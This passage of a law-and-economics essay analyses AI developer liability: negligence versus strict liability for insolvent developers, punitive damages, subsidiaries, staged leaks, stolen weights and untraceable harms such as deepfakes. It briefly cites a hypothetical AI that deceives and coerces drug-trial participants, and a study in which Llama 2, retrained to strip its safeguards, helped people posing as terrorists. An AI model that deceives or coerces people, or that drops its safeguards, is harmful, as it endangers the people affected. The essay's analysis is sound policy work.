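Neither rule makes a developer with less than $600 million take precautions. Shavell suggests that safety regulation could help here, since a regulator can require precautions before anyone is hurt. But the developer would still publish if E were $10 million, because such regulation does not make it pay for the remaining harm. The threat of prison can also influence people who have little money to lose, but it is a costly way to prevent accidents.

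A developer whose assets are small relative to the potential harm may have little reason to buy full liability insurance. If the $1 billion developer were strictly liable, full cover for a careless release would cost at least $100 million, the expected harm, while its own expected loss without insurance would be $16.7 million. Most of the premium would pay for damage that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell finds that an injurer indifferent to risk will never buy such cover voluntarily, and that a risk-averse one will buy it only if its assets are large enough. Under negligence, the developer would spend less on taking care than on insurance.

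### When negligence loses its advantage

Shavell's comparison assumes above all that courts know how much care is appropriate and whether the injurer took it. If a court always found careless developers negligent but also found careful ones negligent 40% of the time, a developer would need about $790 million in assets, rather than $600 million, before it would take precautions.

The result is much worse if the court cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and finds both negligent 40% of the time. Precautions then help a developer only by making an accident less likely, as under strict liability, but the developer pays for only 40% of the accidents that happen. It therefore takes precautions only if it has more than $3.75 billion. Developers with between $1.5 billion and $2 billion would take less care under this negligence rule than under strict liability.

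A standard that is too demanding can also backfire. Suppose the court requires the wasteful $8 million of refusal training from the previous section as well as the usual precautions. A developer that complies gains $12 million, so it complies only if it has more than $1.08 billion. A developer with $800 million would have taken the usual precautions if the court had required only those, but now it takes none.

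The advantage also depends on careless developers paying for all the accidents they cause. Under the rule that Kahan favours, they would pay only for accidents that proper care would have prevented. In the example, 60% of the accidents after a careless release would have happened even with proper care. If courts could identify those accidents, the expected payment would fall from A/60 to A/150, the same amount that precautions save a strictly liable developer. The developer would then take care only if it had at least $1.5 billion, whichever rule applied.

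Shavell also assumes that care is effort that does not use up the injurer's assets, but this assumption matters less here. When care costs money, an injurer that spends more on it has less left for victims to collect, so the victims in effect pay for part of it. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that strict liability then leads to more care than negligence. In the running example, however, the $10 million spent on care would otherwise go to victims only if an accident happened, a 1-in-100 chance. The developer's expected saving is therefore $0.1 million, which lowers the $1.5 billion threshold by only $15 million. The effect would be larger if accidents were likely or precautions used up much of the developer's wealth.

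### Harms that no developer could pay for

Google could pay for the $6 billion worm, but some of the disasters that worry AI researchers would bankrupt any company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of property damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Under strict liability, the developer has a 1% chance of losing everything either way, so it chooses the more profitable release.

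Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer release might also protect the developer from liability. If the developer has $500 billion and only the more dangerous release would count as negligent, that release adds $5 billion to its expected damages. The developer will choose the safer release unless the more dangerous one is at least $5 billion more profitable before damages.

Ramakrishnan concludes that insolvency is a reason not to impose strict liability for the misuse of extremely dangerous capabilities or for catastrophic malfunctions. He acknowledges that real companies may not calculate so carefully, but thinks large commercial ones come closest. He adds that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can argue that following best practice offers some protection from bankruptcy. Under strict liability they would lose this argument, and he fears that executives and programmers who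 are less sensitive to risk would make more of the decisions. This is plausible, but the lawyers could still point out that an accident would destroy the company.

Another of his examples shows the limits of a negligence rule. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes.

| $ million | No programme | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
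|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of programme | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Probability of the disaster | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Cost plus expected harm | 4,000 | 2,010 | 1,050 | 400 |
| Cost plus developer's expected loss if liable | 100 | 60 | 75 | 205 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the more expensive programmes, but this is true only of the advanced one. If the court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it to avoid a total cost of $60 million under the basic one. No court ruling could make the developer spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme when it can limit its costs to $60 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

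The court would therefore get more safety from this developer by requiring the advanced programme than by requiring the comprehensive one, which would be worthwhile for the developer only if it had more than $30 billion. A negligence rule gets more safety from a developer with limited assets than strict liability does, but it cannot make the developer spend more on safety than it stands to lose.

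### Punitive damages for harm that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) estimates that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued in *Lawfare* that tort law should have a subsidiary role in governing advanced AI, partly because of such disasters. Weil replied that courts could make developers pay for these risks before a disaster happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would award the victims punitive damages (damages beyond their losses) based on the larger harm the developer risked.

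Weil imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting people for a trial of a dangerous drug, so it deceives and coerces them into joining. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The court divides the $2 billion among the 100 injured participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

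More generally, a plaintiff would receive punitive damages of

N × (C₁ ÷ C) × (e₁ ÷ e).

N is the expected harm that the developer could not pay for, C₁ is the plaintiff's own loss, and C is the total expected loss from accidents small enough to compensate. The last term compares e₁, which measures how closely the plaintiff's accident is connected with the catastrophic risk, with e, the average for all the smaller accidents. If precautions that halved the chance of the plaintiff's accident would also halve the catastrophic risk, e₁ is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, e₁ is 0.2. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion, each participant suffers one hundredth of the smaller losses, and the last term is 1, so each receives $20 million.

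In the drug trial example, the smaller accident is certain to happen. If it had only a 1-in-10 chance, a $2 billion award would make the developer expect to pay just $200 million. The formula can correct for this because C is an expected loss, so a less likely accident leads to a larger award. But that award would be $20 billion, which the developer might not be able to pay either.

The running example shows how much depends on this probability. Suppose the strictly liable developer has $1 billion, so it could not pay $5 billion of the worm's damage. The expected unpaid harm is $83.3 million for a careless release and $50 million for a careful one. Before anyone writes the destructive worm, an amateur might use the model to write one that does little damage but reveals the danger. The table leaves out the damage from the amateur's worm and the small chance that both worms appear.

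| Developer's payoff, $ million | No punitive damages | Minor worm has a 1-in-10 chance | Minor worm has a 1-in-200 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no precautions | 13.3 | −70 | 8.3 |
| Open, with precautions | 10 | −40 | 5 |

If the minor worm has a 1-in-10 chance of occurring, the award is $833 million against a careless developer and $500 million against a careful one. The developer can pay either amount, so it faces the same expected costs as one that could pay the full $6 billion. It therefore keeps the model closed whatever the value of E. Punitive damages correct for the effect of insolvency under strict liability, but they don't make the developer take the external benefit into account.

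If the chance is 1 in 200, the award would have to be at least $10 billion. The developer can pay only $1 billion, so it expects to pay $5 million in punitive damages and publishes without precautions.

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect such warnings to be rare. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says a few per model would be useful, but developers only need to expect a high probability of one before the catastrophe. Warnings seem more likely for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because criminals also use models for minor cybercrimes, while the first successful biological attack could itself be the catastrophe.

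Developers might also prevent the warnings without reducing the larger danger. Suppose the developer could spend $5 million on training that stopped amateurs from writing minor worms but did not stop the skilled criminal. If this reduced the chance of a minor worm from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200, the developer would gain $3.3 million by publishing without the other precautions. Without this training, it would have kept the model closed.

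In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and says the formula should therefore give heavy weight to the connection between the smaller accident and the catastrophic risk. This would help if a bigger award could make up for fewer warnings, but not once the award exceeds what the developer owns, as it does here. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but he supports other policies in case they arise.

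After the accident in the drug trial, the developer could withdraw the system and retrain it. If the weights had been published, a criminal could still use the same model to write the destructive worm, despite the earlier warning. By then, the developer might already have paid half its assets in punitive damages, leaving less for the worm's victims.

Courts would also have to change the law. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Constitution limits how far such awards can exceed ordinary damages. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil thinks that courts are unlikely to make such a change and that legislation is more promising.

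Even then, a jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. If it put the risk in the drug trial at 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the total award would rise from $2 billion to $4 billion. Weil responds that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and that a jury would have more information because the model had already failed. He adds that occasional mistakes need not distort developers' incentives much if juries are right on average. But a developer that expects an error to bankrupt it cannot rely on later awards to offset that error.

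Courts would also need to decide which harms are too large for ordinary damages. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to have limits of around $10 billion, although his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proved it could insure itself for more. He also wants legislators to require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

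A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make other leading AI companies cover the damages that one of them could not pay. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power and its revenue from AI products. In the running example, the developer would pay its $1 billion and the other companies would pay the remaining $5 billion, fully compensating the victims. But because the developer would lose at most $1 billion, under strict liability it would still publish without precautions unless the other companies could influence its decision.

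### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a state law that relies on strict liability alone. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare it abnormally dangerous to develop, train or release the most advanced models. Developers that had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run would be strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion of property damage.

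Under a separate provision of the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or any model derived from it. This would fill the gap left by the Rhode Island and New York bills, because the developer would be liable even if a criminal had deliberately misused the model.

The general rule covers all catastrophic harm, foreseeable or not, and has no five-year limit, so the bill appears to treat open releases more leniently than closed ones. However, the general rule could also apply to a published model. The bill does not specify whether the open-weight provision replaces that rule or adds to it, so a victim injured in the sixth year might still have a claim.

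If the five-year limit does apply, it makes some releases profitable again, depending on when the harm occurs and not on the size of E. Suppose the worm in the running example is equally likely to appear in each of the ten years after release. A developer that could pay in full would be liable for half the expected harm. It would lose $10 million from a careful release, so it would keep the model closed. If only 30% of the expected harm fell in the first five years, the developer would gain $2 million from a careful release and nothing from a careless one, so it would publish with precautions.

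The bill does nothing to ensure that developers can pay. It requires no insurance or minimum level of assets, and it does not provide for punitive damages. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release. In the running example, only developers with between $1.5 billion and $2 billion would do so. Richer ones would keep their models closed, and poorer ones would publish without precautions. The summary also says a single failure could cause more damage than any insurer could absorb, which suggests that many developers could not absorb it either.

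One provision might even make insolvency more likely, because it could void developers' liability insurance. To stop developers from shifting their liability onto smaller companies, the bill would void any contract that requires someone else to indemnify them. A liability insurance policy is such a contract, and the text makes no exception for it, though a court might well conclude that the legislature did not mean to ban insurance.

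The bill would sometimes let victims turn to a richer company. If several covered developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full damages from any of them, and that developer could then seek part of the money from the others. A parent company that managed the model's release day to day would also be liable, which would limit one way of keeping assets out of victims' reach. But most companies that modify open weights would not have used enough computing power to be covered, and universities are exempt. The original developer would therefore often be the only one strictly liable, although victims could still sue the others for negligence.

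An Illinois bill, SB 3444, takes nearly the opposite approach to disasters of similar size. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect developers from liability if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Its effect on the running example depends on whether skipping the $10 million of precautions counts as reckless. If it does, a developer with more than $600 million would take the precautions, as it would under negligence. If it doesn't, a developer could skip them and still avoid liability by publishing the reports, however much money it had.

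## Can developers place a release beyond the reach of a judgment?

A start-up with $1 billion cannot pay for $6 billion of damage from a worm. A company with $50 billion could, but it might transfer the model to a subsidiary with $100 million, which would then publish it. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) criticise economists, including Shavell, for treating an injurer's wealth as given when companies can arrange to be too poor to pay.

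The difference matters for policy because the law can allow victims to reach assets that a rich company has shielded from their claims, but it can't make a start-up pay money it never had. The liability rule may also be the reason the company separated its assets, whereas the start-up would be poor under any rule.

### When separation pays

The owners of a corporation can normally lose only what they have put into it. This protection, *limited liability*, also covers a parent company that owns a subsidiary. The parent gains by separating a risky activity from its other assets when the liability it avoids exceeds the cost of the separation. According to van ’t Veld and colleagues, a Texas trader offered oil refiners a similar separation in 1990, when Congress was about to remove the limits on liability for oil spills. He would own their oil until it reached them, charging at least ten cents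 a barrel.

In the running example, suppose the $50 billion company can publish the model itself or through the subsidiary with $100 million. The table leaves out the cost of setting up the subsidiary.

| Developer's best choice and payoff, $ million | Parent decides and pays | Through the subsidiary | Gain from separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 20 (publishes with precautions) | 28.3 (publishes without) | 8.3 |
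| Strict liability | 0 (keeps the model closed) | 28.3 (publishes without) | 28.3 |

The subsidiary has a 1-in-60 chance of losing its $100 million, so a careless release costs it only $1.7 million in expected damages. Keeping the subsidiary separate is worth more to the parent under strict liability, because the parent cannot avoid liability under that rule by being careful.

Heavier liability also raises the return on separation. If the worm did $1 billion of damage, a strictly liable parent would publish without precautions and gain $13.3 million, so separation would be worth $15 million. At $2 billion of damage, separation would be worth the full $28.3 million. Greater damage would not raise that value further, because the parent would keep the model closed anyway.

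Under negligence, separation replaces a careful release with a careless one and costs society $30 million, whatever the value of E. Under strict liability, it replaces a closed model with a careless release. Society gains $130 million if E is $200 million and loses $60 million if E is $10 million. Separation can therefore undo overdeterrence, but it also leads developers to release models that society would be better off keeping closed.

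Open weights suit this kind of arrangement unusually well. A company that owns a single oil tanker still has a valuable ship to lose, but a subsidiary that has published its only model owns something anyone can download for free, so its creditors could get almost nothing for it. A foundation could serve the same purpose. A chipmaker, for example, could fund one to publish models and then sell the chips that people run them on. Most subsidiaries and foundations exist for ordinary reasons, though, and a court would find it hard to tell which ones were set up to avoid liability.

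### What companies did in other industries

In 1973, Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone and gave the work to a small company run by two of its former employees. Allied sold the company its raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the government later fined the small company $3.8 million for contamination, but the company never paid because it was worth $32.

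Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for the same pattern across the American economy. They studied which industries small firms entered between 1967 and 1980, when companies became more exposed to claims from workers with occupational diseases. More small firms entered the industries where workers more often encountered carcinogens. They inferred that large companies were moving their dangerous work elsewhere, and estimated that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the country by about 20%.

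That estimate should be treated with caution. Van 't Veld and colleagues point out that small firms would have entered these industries even if no large company had moved anything, because a firm that can go bankrupt instead of paying has lower costs than one that cannot. But they also cite a later study of the same data that found more direct evidence of large companies giving up hazardous stages of production. The diseases also took many years to appear, which gave owners time to take their money out, whereas a criminal might use an open model within months of its release.

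Alberini and Austin compared states with and without strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites. The number of states imposing it rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995. Strict liability seemed to make toxic spills less serious after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that riskier processes had moved to smaller firms. The later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* qualifies this finding by noting that small firms may have specialised in riskier work, but there were not necessarily more of them.

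The best evidence comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021), which studies *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision about who pays to clean up a toxic site when a subsidiary cannot. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts made parent companies pay if they controlled the subsidiary or merely could have controlled it. Others followed the narrower rules of ordinary corporate law. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parent companies gained protection where courts had used those tests, and little changed elsewhere.

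Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of states from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants that shared a parent or used the same chemicals, which makes it less likely that another difference explains the results. In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment did not change noticeably, and the effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay.

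This finding matches what the theory predicts about care. The study is weaker evidence about activity levels, because these companies already had their subsidiaries and factories, whereas a strictly liable AI developer might use a subsidiary to publish a model that it would otherwise keep closed. The effect on care could also be larger for open weights, because a separate federal law still regulated how working plants disposed of their waste, and no American agency regulates published models in a similar way.

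A more recent study of chemical companies found that each additional layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is weaker evidence of causation, since a company with dirtier plants has more reason to add layers.

### When the parent has to pay anyway

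Oil shipping shows that heavier liability does not always lead large companies to hand risky work to smaller ones. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress and many states increased shippers' liability. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) found that the major oil companies ended up carrying more of their own crude oil in American waters than before the spill. Observers had expected them to leave the work to owners of a few run-down ships. Shell did announce that it would send less oil to the United States in its own vessels. The share of tankers in the American trade that belonged to single-ship companies also rose, from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, but most of that period came before the new federal law.

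Brooks's explanation is that a company might have to pay for its contractor's accidents. In his example, the company earns 79 if it does a dangerous job itself, carefully. If it hires a contractor that can pay only half the damages, the two together earn 86, because the contractor takes less care and victims bear part of the harm. Hiring the contractor stops being worthwhile once there is a 70% chance that a court will make the company pay the rest. If the damages double, a 57% chance is enough. Larger damages increase the gain from hiring the contractor if the company avoids liability, but they also increase the loss if a court makes it pay.

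The same is true of the AI developer. Suppose there is some chance that a court will make the parent pay whatever its subsidiary cannot.

| Chance that the parent pays the rest | What a strictly liable parent does |
|---|---|
| Below 24% | Publishes through the subsidiary without precautions |
| 24% to 32% | Publishes through the subsidiary with precautions |
| Above 32% | Keeps the model closed |

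If the worm did $12 billion of damage, a 16% chance would be enough to keep the model closed. In the original example, an 8.5% chance would be enough under negligence to make the parent take precautions, because it has much less to gain by separating. A legislature that prefers strict liability therefore needs stronger rules about parent companies than one that relies on negligence.

Courts can already ignore the separation between a company and its owners, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. Akey and Appel explain that courts do this only when the owner has abused the corporate form, for example by committing fraud or by treating the subsidiary as an extension of itself. A parent company can usually choose a subsidiary's directors, approve its large purchases and set its targets without courts piercing the veil. Courts are more willing to pierce it when the owner is another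 company than when it is an ordinary shareholder, partly because limited liability does less good when the owner is a company. Limited liability lets small investors buy shares without monitoring the managers, but a parent company usually monitors them already.

A parent can also be liable for what it did itself. If it carelessly left dangerous knowledge in a model it trained, victims could try to sue it without piercing the corporate veil. After *Bestfoods*, a parent can still owe cleanup costs if it ran the polluting plant, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill has a similar rule for AI. But a parent could avoid this liability by leaving day-to-day decisions to the subsidiary, and Akey and Appel's results suggest that companies respond when the law moves to a narrower test. A broader test, based on whether the parent could have controlled the release, would cover a parent that delegated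 those decisions. It might also discourage large companies from investing in small open-weight developers whose decisions they don't want to control.

Even if the parent never pays damages, it can lose business if an accident harms its reputation. In the example, however, a strictly liable subsidiary would take the precautions only if the accident would cost the parent more than $1.4 billion in lost business. A company that sells AI services to banks and hospitals might lose that much, but a holding company unknown to the public would not.

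### Anonymous releases and deniable leaks

A developer could also try to avoid liability by hiding its role in the release. It might publish the weights anonymously, or let them leak and claim that someone stole them.

Most companies find anonymity unattractive because they publish models partly to be noticed. An anonymous developer could still use outsiders' improvements, but it could not advertise the model, and any service it built around the model might reveal its identity. If anonymity cut its gain from $30 million to $5 million, a strictly liable developer with enough money to pay damages would lose by publishing anonymously whenever victims had more than a 5% chance of identifying it. Losing credit would deter people less if they want a model to be public for its own sake, such as an employee who disagrees with keeping it closed.

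A leak preserves more of the benefit because everyone knows whose model it is, so the developer can sell related services while denying that it chose to publish. But the developer then has to admit that it could not protect its most valuable files, which may worry business customers and help victims argue that its security was careless. The employees who arranged the leak would also have to keep quiet.

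Two well-known models have leaked. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model appeared online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to belong to the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked an old version.

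Neither case is evidence of a deliberate leak. The senators came closest to suggesting one in their letter to Meta, published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, when they noted that Meta called the release a leak although its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its commercial success. But they mainly complained that Meta should have known the model would spread, which is an accusation of carelessness. Meta's later conduct also suggests that it saw more value in publishing under its own name. That June, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a version that businesses could use, and in July Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2.

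### Liability for stolen weights

Once weights are public, the danger is the same however they got out. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested this danger in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* by asking 17 people to pose as terrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary Llama 2 almost always refused openly malicious requests, but a version retrained for about $200 to remove its safeguards nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours allowed, although one participant came close.

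One proposal would make developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by a model's weights, whether they published the weights on purpose, released them by accident, or lost them to an employee or an outside attacker. The comparison is with nuclear plants, whose owners are responsible for damage regardless of fault.

Extending strict liability to leaked weights removes the reason to stage a leak. Suppose a deniable leak would bring the developer $15 million, half of what it would gain by publishing openly, and keeping the model closed would bring nothing. If strict liability covered only weights that a developer chose to publish, a company that could pay damages in full would gain $15 million from a leak. If the rule also covered leaks, the company would expect to pay $100 million and would lose $85 million. Publishing openly would bring the same liability and twice the income, so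 faking a theft would have no advantage.

The rule also encourages honest developers to protect their weights. If a closed model had a 10% chance of being stolen and published, the expected harm would be $10 million. Security that cost $4 million and reduced the chance to 3% would reduce that by $7 million, so a strictly liable developer would pay for it. The developer would still expect to pay $3 million for thefts that reasonable security could not stop, such as those by a foreign intelligence service.

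That $3 million is a real cost of having built the model, so economists would not object in principle to the developer bearing it. But making the developer pay can deter useful conduct, as strict liability for publishing can. Meta's limited release of LLaMA allowed researchers at Stanford to build a model called Alpaca. If sharing a model with researchers was worth $20 million to them and created $10 million of expected harm from leaks, sharing would be worthwhile. Yet a developer that earned nothing from it and had to pay for the harm would refuse. In 2023, VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported a similar worry among some experts, that the senators' letter endangered open-source AI. A developer that expected to pay for every theft might also delay reporting one, although an early warning could help others prepare.

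A negligence rule would be more lenient towards developers whose weights are really stolen, because one that had paid for the $4 million of security would owe nothing if a thief got through anyway. Ramakrishnan lists the storage of weights among the activities that product liability has trouble covering, so a claim over stolen weights under current American law would probably depend on negligence. But a developer could install good security and then leak the model deliberately. With $15 million to gain and $100 million of expected damages if it were caught, it would profit if the chance of being caught was below 15%. Access records and watermarked copies would raise that chance. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral file carried a watermark, which can help to show whose copy was leaked.

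Neither rule about leaks would do much about the subsidiary with $100 million, because it can publish the weights under its own name, accept full responsibility and go bankrupt. Gopal and colleagues would therefore also require developers to carry insurance.

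## What happens when victims do not sue or cannot trace the model?

Even a rich company that publishes a model under its own name can escape liability if its victims have no reason to sue or cannot prove which model harmed them.

Suppose the harm in the running example comes from fraud instead of a worm. After a careful release, criminals use the model to write convincing messages, and 200,000 people lose $300 each, for a total of $60 million, the same as the expected harm from the worm. If a claim costs $5,000 to bring, nobody sues and the developer pays nothing. The developer therefore publishes without precautions, as it would with no liability, and the harm rises to $100 million. Choosing strict liability over negligence makes no difference, because no case reaches a court under either rule.

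### Private and social reasons to sue

Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argues that people may bring too many lawsuits because they ignore the legal costs their suits impose on others, or too few because they ignore the value of making injurers more careful.

In the fraud example, $10 million of precautions would prevent $40 million of harm, so a credible threat of lawsuits would be worth $30 million to society. But no victim has a reason to sue, because she can win at most $300. Bringing 200,000 separate claims would cost the victims $1 billion, far more than the $30 million gain, so society needs a cheaper way to bring them.

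The opposite problem arises if 10,000 people lose $6,000 each. The total loss is again $60 million, but now every victim has a reason to sue, because a claim costs them $5,000. If each claim also costs the developer $5,000, the two sides together spend $100 million on a dispute over $60 million. That spending is wasted if the developer has already taken every sensible precaution and would publish the weights anyway.

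Lawsuits over closed models can also make the developer fix the model. WXXI News' *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports on five plaintiffs who allege that people used AI image generators to turn photographs of them as minors into sexual images. They are seeking money and better safeguards from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, which runs the closed chatbot Grok, and Stability AI, which publishes the Stable Diffusion models. SpaceXAI could add safeguards to Grok for every user, but Stability AI could not add them to copies that people have already downloaded. A lawsuit over open weights therefore prevents harm mainly if developers expect it before they publish.

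### How much harm is there?

The best evidence of scale concerns deepfakes, realistic fake images of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making them, mostly on the website Civitai. People had downloaded these variants about 15 million times since November 2022. In a closer analysis of 2,000 variants built on the open model families Stable Diffusion and Flux, 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

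Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one person can download many variants and each variant can produce any number of images. The counts also leave out variants shared privately. The researchers could tell which open model a variant came from because the variant's name usually identified it, but a woman who finds a fake picture of herself may have only the picture. A fraudulent message or a cloned voice doesn't reveal which model produced it either, so comparable figures for fraud and impersonation are hard to find.

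A fake sexual image can do much more damage than the loss of $300, so its victim may be willing to pay for a lawsuit. Her problem is more likely to be proof. A closed service may have that proof but may not share it. According to a complaint described by WXXI News, one plaintiff's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 images and videos of her. SpaceXAI allegedly reported him only once and, despite several official requests, withheld his IP address, which could have helped identify him. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes another case, in which the plaintiff says that Grok posted the altered picture on X, so she knew where it came from.

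An open model can leave records too if someone runs it as a service. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a test by the nonprofit AI Forensics, which set up an image-editing tool on Hugging Face that collected requests without producing any images. The tool received 1,081 requests within a week, 73% of them sexual. Whoever hosts a model can see such requests, but nobody but the user can see them when the model runs on a home computer.

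### Choosing the release that is harder to trace

Suppose a careful open release would cause $80 million of expected harm and a closed release $20 million. The $60 million difference is the additional harm from publishing used in the running example. Victims can trace 10% of the harm from the open model and 60% of the harm from the closed one. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $8 million if it publishes and $12 million if it does not. Liability therefore gives the developer a $4 million incentive to publish, even though publishing causes four times as much expected harm.

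Ramakrishnan believes that this perverse incentive exists under either liability rule, but that negligence partly offsets it because a court may fault the developer for choosing the riskier form of release without a good reason. Strict liability lacks this offset because the developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not its choice was reasonable.

The table tests his claim, assuming that an open release without precautions would cause $120 million of harm and that victims could again trace 10% of it.

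| Developer's payoff, $ million | Closed release | Open, no precautions | Open, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all harm traced | −20 | −90 | −60 |
| Strict liability, 60% traced if closed and 10% if open | −12 | 18 | 12 |
| Negligence, court considers only precautions | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Negligence, court faults any open release | 0 | 18 | 12 |

Negligence does better than strict liability here, but mainly for a different reason from the one Ramakrishnan gives. If the court considers only precautions, a developer that takes them pays no damages under either form of release, so liability no longer favours open release. Taking precautions also saves the developer $12 million in expected damages, more than the precautions cost. Under strict liability, they would save only $4 million, less than they cost, so the developer skips them.

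If the court instead finds the developer at fault for any open release, as Ramakrishnan suggests it might when there is no good reason for one, liability gives the developer a reason to keep the model closed. But the expected damages of $12 million are less than the $30 million gain from a careless release. The developer therefore still publishes the model, and it skips the precautions because they would not protect it in court. It would keep the model closed only if victims could trace more than 25% of the open model's harm, or more than 40% under strict liability.

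Ramakrishnan also points out that courts often demand less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, the court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would help a victim who knows which model a criminal used but cannot prove that he would have failed without it, though it would not help much if she cannot identify the model.

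Strict liability can also discourage developers from keeping records. If the closed service in the example deleted its logs and the traced share fell from 60% to 10%, its expected payments would fall from $12 million to $2 million. A developer of open weights would have a similar reason not to add a watermark that identified its model. The law can require such measures. Hawkins and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic media. But a mark that shows only that a picture is artificial does not identify the developer, and a user with the weights may be able to remove it.

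### Class actions and statutory damages

A class action makes small claims affordable by combining them in one case. If a case for all 200,000 fraud victims cost $5 million, it would be well worth bringing to recover $60 million. But the victims would have to show that the same model had harmed them, although they may have dealt with different criminals using different modified versions. A court could order a closed service to produce its logs, but the developer of downloaded weights would have none. If only 10% of the victims could prove the connection, they would recover $6 million, and the developer would avoid paying the other $54 million.

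A legislature could instead set statutory damages, a fixed sum that each victim can claim without proving the size of her loss. This is particularly useful for harms that are hard to value, such as humiliation. But in the fraud example, no fixed sum would both make individual lawsuits worthwhile and limit the developer's payments to the $60 million of harm. If 20,000 victims can trace the model, awards of $3,000 each would total $60 million, but nobody would spend $5,000 to win $3,000. An award above $5,000 would make suing worthwhile, but the developer would then pay more than $100 million. Making it pay each victim $3,000 plus legal costs would bring the total to $160 million.

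A class action with an award of $3,000 per person could avoid this problem, but to choose that figure, the legislature would need to know what share of victims can trace the model. If 30% could, the same award would cost the developer $180 million.

In January 2026, Hendrix reported that the US Senate had unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit AI-generated images sue in federal court. This right would help only victims who can find out whom to sue.

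### Multiplying the damages

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages for deterrence only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula divides the harm by the chance of being held liable. If that chance is 10%, the injurer should pay ten times the harm when held liable, so that its average payment equals the harm. Weil's punitive damages address a different problem, disasters too large for the developer to pay for.

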